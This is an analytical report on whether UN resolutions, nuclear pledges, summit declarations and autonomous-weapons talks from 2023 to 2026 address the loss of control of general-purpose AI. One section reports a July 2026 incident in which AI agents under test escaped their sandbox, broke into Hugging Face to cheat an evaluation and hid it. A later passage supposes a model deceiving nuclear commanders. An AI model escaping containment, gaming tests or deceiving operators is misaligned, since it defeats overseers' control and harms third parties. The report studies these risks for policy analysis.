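# Whether official military and security dialogues name the loss of control of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

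## What loss of control means and how to look for it in official texts

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. Governments worry about this alongside more familiar dangers of advanced AI, such as deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunction. Since 2023, states have discussed AI in many military and security settings: statements on nuclear weapons, disarmament resolutions at the United Nations, meetings of defence ministers, summits on military AI, the UN Security Council, and talks between the United States and China. Judging whether officials in those settings have named the loss of control of general-purpose AI requires close attention to wording, because diplomats have for years used the word "control" to mean something else.

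### The definitions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The printed list of nominating countries and organisations includes China but not the United States. According to the report's disclaimer, no government has to agree with its contents.

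Their glossary defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI. Control is the ability to influence how a system behaves, including the ability to halt it. In a loss of control scenario, one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Misalignment is an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

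Misalignment and loss of control often appear in the same sentence, but misalignment is only a possible cause of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues think people would lose control only if three conditions coincided: a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment can create the propensity. It can arise because developers set a goal that only approximates what they wanted, or because a model learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, but this led to no loss of control. Loss of control could also occur without misalignment, if a person deliberately instructed an obedient system to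 escape oversight.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a situation must be to count. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower threshold. The Panel, 40 experts who work under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, counts any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers uses a similar definition, covering the risk that humans lose the ability to control, modify or shut down a model, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International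 Peace Research Institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) broadens the term in a different way, to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

These differing definitions make lawmakers' work harder. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) opens by complaining that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the phrase means, though it already appears in Californian legislation and in the EU code. The less demanding definition is safer for reading diplomatic texts. If officials write that people must remain able to stop a general-purpose system, that should count as naming loss of control, whether or not they add that control could be lost permanently. A stricter rule would mostly measure how closely diplomats follow the technical literature.

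Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, while others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, based on evidence from before December 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper from October, finds only "weak plausibility" for the scenarios and recommends continued monitoring. It also notes that national institutes have different remits. South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So a government may leave loss of control out of a document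 because it doubts the risk or because it considers the risk another office's job, and the document alone is not enough to tell which.

### Two meanings of "control"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, mainly under a 1981 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and human control has been the main issue. Some states pressed for "meaningful human control". Bruun and colleagues write that support grew in 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", although states still disagreed over whether the laws of war already require it. Austria and Pakistan think they do, but the United States disagrees.

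These negotiators want to secure human control over the use of force, meaning that a person, not a machine, decides on an attack and answers for it. A weapon can work perfectly and still violate this requirement if its makers built it, and its commanders deployed it, to fire on its own.

Control over a general-purpose system is a separate issue from control over weapons. It concerns whether the people responsible can steer the system, confine it and switch it off, and they can fail to do so in a bank or a research laboratory without any military involvement. One test is to remove the weapon from the sentence and check whether the concern still applies.

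The test matters because the same phrase can express both worries. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on AI in the military domain (the UN's term for all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons) lists the loss of human control as a challenge, so a keyword search would flag it. But according to Bruun and colleagues' summary, the report is concerned with such loss "especially in the context of the use of force", so most of the worry disappears if no weapon is involved. By contrast, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the margins of the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. That wording applies with or without a weapon. The wording of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI needs the same check.

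Armed forces can use general-purpose models for planning, and a model that evaded its operators in that role would raise both concerns. A text's focus on military use therefore doesn't show which kind of control it is about.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows that control of general-purpose AI can fail on its own. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that it was handling a security incident at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been running cybersecurity evaluations on several models under reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research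 model was responsible for most of this. dpa-AFX reported that about 1,200 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the UN Panel examined.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical post-mortem thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

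OpenAI describes the models' actions in the Hugging Face intrusion as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The UN Panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Ordinary errors happen when a system lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and making the system more competent usually helps. A misaligned system's actions work together towards a goal its users did not intend, so greater competence can make the problem worse. The Panel considers the July agents misaligned because they pursued "cheating" on an evaluation, a goal that no developer had assigned, and went to great lengths to hide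 it.

The Panel accepts, up to a point, a more mundane reading of the incident, in which the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this reading, since OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A government that preferred this reading could discuss everything that happened as a cyber incident without using the word "control".

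On either reading, the agents used no weapon and broke no military rule. A requirement that a human approve every attack would never have applied, because nobody was deciding whether to use force. The July incident could happen again even if every safeguard from the autonomous weapons talks became law.

The incident was still not a loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because people stopped it. The Panel finds that a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and says that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may now bear on collective security and no longer just on how companies govern themselves, which is a reason to look for the subject on the agendas of security officials.

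### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, is a civilian text that serves as a standard of comparison. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on it in November 2023 at the summit at Bletchley Park in England. The countries included China and the United States but not Russia.

The relevant passage concerns the "frontier" of AI, which the declaration defines as highly capable general-purpose models, and some potentially harmful narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The countries wrote that substantial risks may arise there from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also encouraged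 developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

The declaration uses the phrase "issues of control" twice but never "loss of control", and it doesn't mention weapons or armed forces. The wording is soft and leaves open whether lost control could be regained. Still, a reader in 2023 could hardly have mistaken the subject, because the declaration ties control to alignment with human intent and is about general-purpose systems.

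Bletchley is a high standard for texts from defence ministers' meetings, because the summit was held specifically to discuss frontier safety. Even the civilian summit series moved away from the topic. Bruun and colleagues recount that the organisers of the Paris meeting in February 2025 broadened the agenda beyond frontier risks, and that some participants regretted the lack of an ambitious safety commitment in the final declaration. Still, Bletchley shows that the United States and China could both endorse a sentence about AI control and human intent in 2023, so diplomatic impossibility is a poor explanation if later texts avoid such a sentence.

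### Three questions and a list of words

Three questions are enough to compare that declaration with a nuclear statement or a note on a phone call between defence ministers.

1. Which system does the text concern: a weapon, nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order, launch or withhold nuclear weapons), military AI in general, or general-purpose AI?
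2. Which failure does it have in view: misuse by people, malfunction, or loss of control?
3. What does it commit states to: a bare mention, further talk, or a measure?

The Bletchley Declaration explicitly names general-purpose AI as the system and misuse as a failure. It also covers loss of control in substance, on the lower bar, though a strict reader could fairly object that "issues" of control are less than its loss. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home, support a network of research on frontier safety, and meet again in 2024. These are commitments to further talk and research, and none would restrain a developer. An incident channel, an agreed line through which one government can alert another to a serious AI incident, would count as a measure, but it belongs with the US–China talks. Further talk can still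 be useful. The *International AI Safety Report*, which has a whole section on loss of control, originated in a mandate from Bletchley.

A short list of search terms helps find the passages in long documents that are relevant to these questions. The table shows the hits in the Bletchley Declaration and some ways a hit elsewhere can mislead.

| Term | In the Bletchley Declaration | What to watch for elsewhere |
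|---|---|---|
| loss of control | absent; "issues of control" twice | may mean that no human decides on an attack |
| alignment | once, with "human intent" | may mean agreement between policies or allies |
| misalignment | absent | may mean disagreement between governments |
| general-purpose | once | may concern what a model can do, with no mention of control |
| frontier | eight times | may mean advanced technology of any kind |
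| AGI | absent | stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks |
| superintelligence | absent | "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026 |
| unintended | once, with "issues of control" | often goes with escalation between states |
| emergent | absent; the verb "emerge" once | "emerging technologies" is a stock phrase of the weapons talks |

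"Emergent" is on the list because researchers use it for capabilities that arise unexpectedly during training. A match for any of the nine terms only identifies a sentence worth reading. The absence of all nine is more informative but still not conclusive, because officials can use plain words to describe a system that people can't switch off.

### What kind of text it is

The same sentence carries different weight depending on who had to agree to it. A General Assembly resolution usually leaves a record of votes. Drafts on disarmament are voted on first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then in the full Assembly. The Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to six, as Bruun and colleagues report. The United States voted against it after supporting the previous year's text. These records show which states accepted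 the text as a whole and which changed their position, but not which paragraphs they objected to.

Every party to a negotiated declaration such as Bletchley's has agreed to every word of it. But any party may have insisted on a softer phrase or had a sentence struck out, and the published text will not show it. Refusals to sign are also informative. China signed the Paris declaration of 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

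Chairs have more freedom because they write for themselves. At Bletchley, the UK Government also issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its capacity as chair, so it would be a mistake to attribute a sentence in it to China or India. Another chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covers a session with only ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies, and does not list China. In a press release, the UK Government (2023) praised its own summit's declaration as a "world-first agreement". Treating these documents as a single "Bletchley outcome" would credit Beijing with positions on testing that it never took. Reports by the UN Secretary-General need similar care. His 2025 report on military AI summarises 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, and a concern in it may come from only a handful of senders.

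A readout is one government's own published summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have agreed to any of it. It is the weakest of these sources as evidence about the meeting, but for many military talks it is the only one. Officials may leave a subject out because it was sensitive, because their counterparts asked them to, because the discussion made no progress, or because the summary is short. An omission therefore shows that a government chose not to publicise the subject, but doesn't prove that nobody raised it. If both governments publish readouts and neither mentions loss of control, the subject was more likely to have been marginal at most, though they could also have agreed to keep it private. If one government writes that it raised the risk, that is decent evidence that it did, but not that the other side agreed.

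## Statements on AI and nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the narrowest setting in which states discuss AI, and the one where they have made their plainest promise, that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have made this promise in some form. They are four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

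Although the promise concerns weapons and may seem irrelevant to general-purpose AI, one could argue that it already covers the worst case. If a human always decides on nuclear use, an AI system that escapes control can't start a nuclear war, so diplomats don't need to name loss of control separately. Whether this argument holds depends on the wording of the promise, which has changed from text to text.

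### The promise from 2022 to 2024

The United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They repeated the promise in October 2025 in an explanation of vote that France delivered at the UN for all three. *Explanation of vote* (2025) says they have long been committed to human involvement and control in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. By then Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden, and his administration kept the pledge even though it had turned the United States against a UN text on autonomous weapons.

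The three governments make a fairly broad promise of human control and involvement at every critical step in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Leaders making these decisions depend on satellite and radar warnings, intelligence assessments, and advisers who set out the options. Others then transmit the order and carry it out. The governments don't explain how much a person has to understand or check to count as involved.

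China took longer to commit itself. In September 2024 it did not sign the document of a summit on military AI in Seoul, which contained a similar nuclear pledge (GZERO Media, 2024). Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly later quoted those words as an affirmation both countries made on 16 November 2024 in the context of military AI. The United States did not dispute the quotation when it explained its vote on the text containing it.

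The Lima sentence is narrower than the three-power formula because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could automate its early warning, its analysis of options and the transmission of orders, and still comply. The sentence matters mostly because of who agreed to it. Both texts are promises about what people will do, and neither mentions any way AI might fail, so a reader can't tell from them what the governments feared.

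### The General Assembly's 2025 resolution

Mexico led a more explicit initiative, beginning consultations in July 2025 and bringing a draft to the First Committee in October. The United Nations' record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications systems* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Ten more countries joined as sponsors, and none of the sixteen has nuclear weapons.

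The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, published under the same title (UN General Assembly, 2025). In the main paragraph, it "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of the systems through which states command them, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

The other operative paragraphs are milder. The Assembly urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its agenda for 2026. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Mexico assured delegates that the text would create no new process and cost nothing.

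Two paragraphs of the preamble describe what might go wrong. In one, the Assembly worries that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and oversight, distort the setting in which leaders decide, and leave them less time to respond. The other lists failings of the technology itself:

- malfunction, exploitation and intrusion
- cognitive and automation biases that affect training data and the design of algorithms
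- "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings", which these limitations could produce

The Assembly warns that such failings could lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The word "hallucinations" in the list usually refers to the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, which suggests that the drafters had chatbot-like systems in mind as well as older military software. The difference matters because, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), today's deep learning models, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, would bring different and larger challenges than the AI techniques that nuclear-weapon states already use in their command systems.

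This is the closest the resolution comes to discussing general-purpose AI, but it does not address loss of control. The Assembly attributes all the failings to "inherent technical limitations", so the danger it describes is error. The resolution does not address misalignment, which the UN's scientific panel on AI treats as a separate problem from error. Of the nine search terms, only "unintended" appears, and both times it describes the use of a nuclear weapon, not the behaviour of an AI system.

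The Assembly's worry about reduced human control is mostly specific to nuclear weapons, because it concerns control over launch decisions and the systems that serve them. Its worry about hallucinations would also apply to AI outside nuclear command, but that worry is about accuracy rather than loss of control.

### The votes

States voted on the text as a whole and separately on two of its paragraphs. The figures are votes for, votes against and abstentions, in the order the UN prints them.

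| Put to the vote | First Committee, 31 October 2025 | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Preamble paragraph on AI failings | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Return to the agenda in 2026 | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

The United Nations record of the committee votes shows that Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the whole text. The Central African Republic joined them in voting against it in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

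China, India and Pakistan abstained in the committee. China appears to have abstained in the Assembly too, because it is not among the nine states that voted against, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, says that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text in committee, and no NATO member did either. The 29 NATO members other than France, the United Kingdom and the United States all abstained. Australia, an American ally outside NATO, voted in favour.

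The votes of the nuclear-armed states and their allies are poor evidence that these governments want machines to make launch decisions, and the separate votes on parts of the text suggest the opposite. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on this draft. The committee voted separately on the paragraph about AI failings and the one about the 2026 agenda, but not on human control, the resolution's central demand. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for disarmament campaigners, understandably read the votes of the nuclear-armed states and their allies as a signal of "grave danger".

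### Why the nuclear powers objected

France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave one reason for opposing the resolution, which was that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then restated their own commitment to human control. Their reason only weakly explains why they opposed a demand that matches their declared policy. They may also have disliked the Assembly making demands about some of their most secret systems, though they didn't say so.

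According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability. He wanted talks on these issues to take place mainly among the states that possess nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

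States that voted differently also made versions of the point about definitions. India explained its abstention at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It holds that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it thought the subject needed more deliberation because states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts. India also thought that AI might improve nuclear command, and it didn't want to stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text ignored what is specific about ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

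Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about AI failings. It objected that malfunction, exploitation and intrusion are risks of digital systems generally, and that the wording might exaggerate by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Since even this wording drew a technical objection from a friendly state, a more speculative sentence about AI systems pursuing their own goals would probably have lost more votes.

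Some supporters wanted a stronger resolution. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament for a compromise that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support. Zimbabwe wanted protection against mistaken, accidental or malicious AI-related command and communications. "Malicious" might cover a system that acts against its operators, but it more naturally describes people who misuse one.

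### The occasions for further talks in 2026

Resolution 80/23 gave states a reason to return to the subject in the First Committee in autumn 2026. The agenda item allows a sponsor to table a new draft but doesn't require one. A new draft could fairly easily address the Western objection by saying more about the benefits of AI. Japan, which abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, might then support it. Russia would be harder to satisfy because it objected to the forum as well as the text. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

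The Assembly also asked for work on human control in "meetings of parties to relevant treaties". The NPT's 2026 Review Conference, where members assess how the treaty is working, was an obvious place for it. Language agreed there would matter because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all belong to the treaty. It would not apply to India, Israel or Pakistan, which have never joined.

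A meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 was closer to the format that Russia had asked for. It also mattered because the resolution cites pledges by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia, the only other nuclear power recognised by the NPT. A three-way statement repeating the Lima sentence would have provided a Russian pledge.

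NDTV, however, mentions the three-way meeting only in passing, because talks between Trump and Xi had run over and kept Vladimir Putin waiting. The pledge of greater cooperation on AI in its report comes from China's readout of the Trump–Xi talks, so crediting it to Russia or treating it as a nuclear commitment would be a mistake. The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached that month was also bilateral.

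The three questions give these answers for the texts that have agreed wording:

| Text | Which system? | Which failure? | What commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power pledge, 2022, repeated in 2025 | Nuclear command, from informing a decision to executing it | None named | A statement of national policy |
| Lima sentence, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None named | A joint affirmation |
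| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications, with or without AI | Reduced human control over nuclear systems; malfunction, intrusion, bias and false outputs | A non-binding demand, a request to publish policies, and further talks |

### What a "human decides" rule covers

All three texts are incompatible with letting a machine order a nuclear strike, even to retaliate after an attack has killed a country's leaders. Under the rule, the machine has no authority to fire at all, so it makes no difference whether a wrongful launch would result from a faulty sensor, a software bug or a misaligned general-purpose model.

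The pledges therefore cover one form of loss of control, possibly the most dangerous one. But they address only opportunity, one of the three conditions for losing control that Bengio and colleagues set out. Reserving the launch decision for people removes one opportunity and leaves all others open. It does not change what AI systems can do or how they tend to behave.

Human control over the decision is a weaker safeguard when the human relies on what an AI system reports. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, relays a warning from many experts that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty or misguided launch. If a president orders a strike because a model has mistaken a training exercise for an attack, a human has still made the decision, which satisfies the Lima sentence. The three-power formula covers more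 of this case because it extends to the actions that inform a decision. The resolution goes further by naming misleading outputs as a danger.

Deception by an AI system would be worse than error because it would be harder to catch. If a general-purpose model summarising intelligence for a nuclear command had acquired a goal that its operators didn't intend, a human would still make the decision, but the model could leave out whatever would make its operators doubt it. Officials often catch honest mistakes by comparing sources, because the mistakes don't fit together. A deceptive system would try to make its account fit, and a more capable one would do this better. This case is hypothetical, as no public evidence suggests that any state runs such a system in its nuclear command, but it is the kind that people worried about loss of control have in mind.

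In these texts, no government has committed itself to reading "human control" as ruling out deception of the person in control. The phrase can reasonably be read that way, since a person who has been deceived isn't really in control, and the three-power wording leaves room for this reading. But "human control" could also mean only that a person gives the order, which would leave deception outside the rule. The complaints from Russia, India and Switzerland have force on this point. A rule that the person must have a true picture of the situation and be able to check it would be far more demanding, and states would have to say how they intend to meet it.

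The pledges mostly concern what a state builds into its own nuclear systems, and intrusion from outside is a different problem. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, without instructions to attack it. The incident shows that an AI system can enter a network whose owner never chose to use that system. A promise not to delegate launch decisions does little to prevent this, because such an intrusion can happen without anyone delegating a decision to AI. The incident doesn't show that such agents could reach a nuclear network, which is presumably much harder to enter.

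Resolution 80/23 comes closest to covering this case. It requires human control over nuclear command systems whether or not they contain AI, so a state that lost control of them to an intruding AI agent would not meet this requirement. The resolution also lists "intrusion" as a danger, but the Assembly treats it as a weakness of the AI inside the system and does not consider that the intruder might be an AI. Protecting nuclear networks against such an agent would require cybersecurity by the state and containment by the developer, and the resolution calls for neither.

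Finally, an AI system could contribute to a nuclear crisis without interacting with any nuclear system. If agents that had escaped their developer's control damaged a country's power grid or military satellites, its leaders might blame a rival state and retaliate. Humans would make every decision along the way, in full compliance with all three texts. The leaders would need a quick and credible way to learn that escaped agents, not the rival's armed forces, had carried out the attack. The confidence-building measures that the Assembly requested could in principle include a channel for this, but the request covers only human control of nuclear command.

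## UN disarmament texts on autonomous weapons and military AI

Since 2023 the First Committee has sent the General Assembly a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it added one on "artificial intelligence in the military domain", and its newest AI subject is nuclear command. General-purpose AI is more likely to come up under the military domain heading, which is wider and includes planning and intelligence. But diplomats took up this wider subject after a decade of argument about weapons, and they brought their ideas about human control from that debate.

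### The autonomous weapons resolutions

Austria and a group of partners sponsored the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the full text of the latest, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 80/57. The resolution does not define autonomous weapons systems. Its title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the Assembly mostly drops "lethal" in the body. The wording matters because states disagree about whether a rule should cover weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

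The resolution has even less on human control than the nuclear texts do. The Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", so that someone is responsible and accountable and states comply with international law. The resolution does not contain the word "control" or any of the nine search terms, and it uses "emerging" only to describe technologies and an arms race.

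The Assembly is concerned about an arms race, worsening conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Nearly all of these are things that people or governments would do, and none clearly concerns the weapon itself going wrong. "Miscalculations" might include a machine's error, but it more naturally means a leader's misjudgement.

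That omission is a little surprising, since Mexico's nuclear resolution from the same session covers malfunction, bias and hallucinated output. The Committee was evidently willing to describe technical failure. A more likely explanation than reluctance is that many states object to autonomous weapons even when they work as designed, so they have less need to base their objections on malfunctions.

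The 2025 text is also weaker on follow-up than the 2024 one. In 2024 the Assembly ordered two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. Bruun and colleagues write that many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, two subjects that the Geneva talks on the laws of war tend to leave out. In 2025 the Assembly only encouraged "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this a modest approach and regrets that states had not demanded negotiations. The campaign itself demands "meaningful human control over the use of force", so even the resolution's strongest critics wanted more of the same kind of control.

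### The expert group's draft

A group of governmental experts does the detailed drafting in Geneva, where it has worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. The group had until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, updates a "rolling text" as states comment on it.

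States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so they have been negotiating a "working characterisation". In the common version that Bruun and colleagues give, the weapon can "identify, select and engage targets without human intervention". States have argued over nearly every part of it. India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count only if it performs all three functions, partly because they fear that a looser test would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it. Bruun and colleagues see these as disputes about how many weapons a future rule would cover.

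Neither side's version depends on the type of software in the weapon. A drone steered by a general-purpose model would qualify, and so would one running a much simpler program that did the same things. The group can therefore regulate a weapon containing general-purpose AI without discussing general-purpose AI. But a model that suggests targets for a person to choose from falls outside the characterisation, however capable it is.

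The chair put the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the rolling text as a compromise between states that wanted meaningful human control and states that thought the human role depended on the circumstances. Most states supported including both "control" and "judgment" because they help keep an attack lawful in different ways. Most also agreed that the amount of control should vary with the context.

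One of India and Israel's reservations bears directly on loss of control. They asked whether the phrase would require control and judgment in a weapon's design and deployment as well as its use. If it applied only to use, a commander could satisfy it by supervising a particular attack, but if it also applied to design, someone might have to check what a learning system had learned before it went into a weapon. Misalignment usually begins during design, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place. The expert group has a legal reason to care about design, but if it decided that the phrase covers all three stages, it would come closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in resolution 80/57 does.

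Even then, the rule would protect people from the weapon's attacks. The group has already agreed on a principle about who is accountable for an attack, which is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

### Two more years of talks

The experts' mandate ended before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Before it, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, that effort failed. States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

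The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which helps explain the result, since one government can block a text that all the others support. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings, and that the final bargaining ran past four in the morning. Nuclear diplomacy had fared worse that year. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reached no consensus at their review conference in May, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. By comparison, an agreement to keep drafting has some value. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that others would see the glass as half empty.

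The conference's chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said the next two years would help determine which autonomous weapons the laws of war should forbid and which ones states could permit under regulation. That question concerns categories of weapon. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) mentions in passing that some experts warn of such systems "going rogue", which sounds much more like loss of control. But the outlet includes the phrase as background and does not attribute it to any government.

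A rogue weapon would be a serious problem, and requiring that operators be able to call off an attack would help against it. But it would be a narrower problem than a general-purpose model evading its developers, because a rule for weapons stops applying once the model runs somewhere else. This convention is also an unpromising place to widen the subject, because it works by consensus, and Russia and the United States already oppose binding rules on the weapons that everyone agrees are within its scope.

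### The military AI resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea started the wider series of UN texts on military AI with a draft resolution in October 2024. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists 22 original sponsors of the draft, including the United States. The resulting resolution, 79/239, passed with 159 votes in favour, two against and five abstentions, according to HCSS, a Dutch think tank. The Assembly used it to ask the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

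A year later the United States voted against the follow-up resolution. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to five, with five abstentions. This is the count read out at the meeting and recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Bjertén and Varella also give 163 in favour, but Klare gives 166. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to five. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

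The main novelty was a modest three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to companies, academics and campaigners. Delegates nevertheless voted separately on fourteen paragraphs. The most votes against any of them was four, on the paragraph that set out the format of the Geneva meeting. The sixth preambular paragraph, one of those that Russia criticised for emphasising risks, received no votes against and eight abstentions. Disputes over the text were mostly about process, law and the word "responsible".

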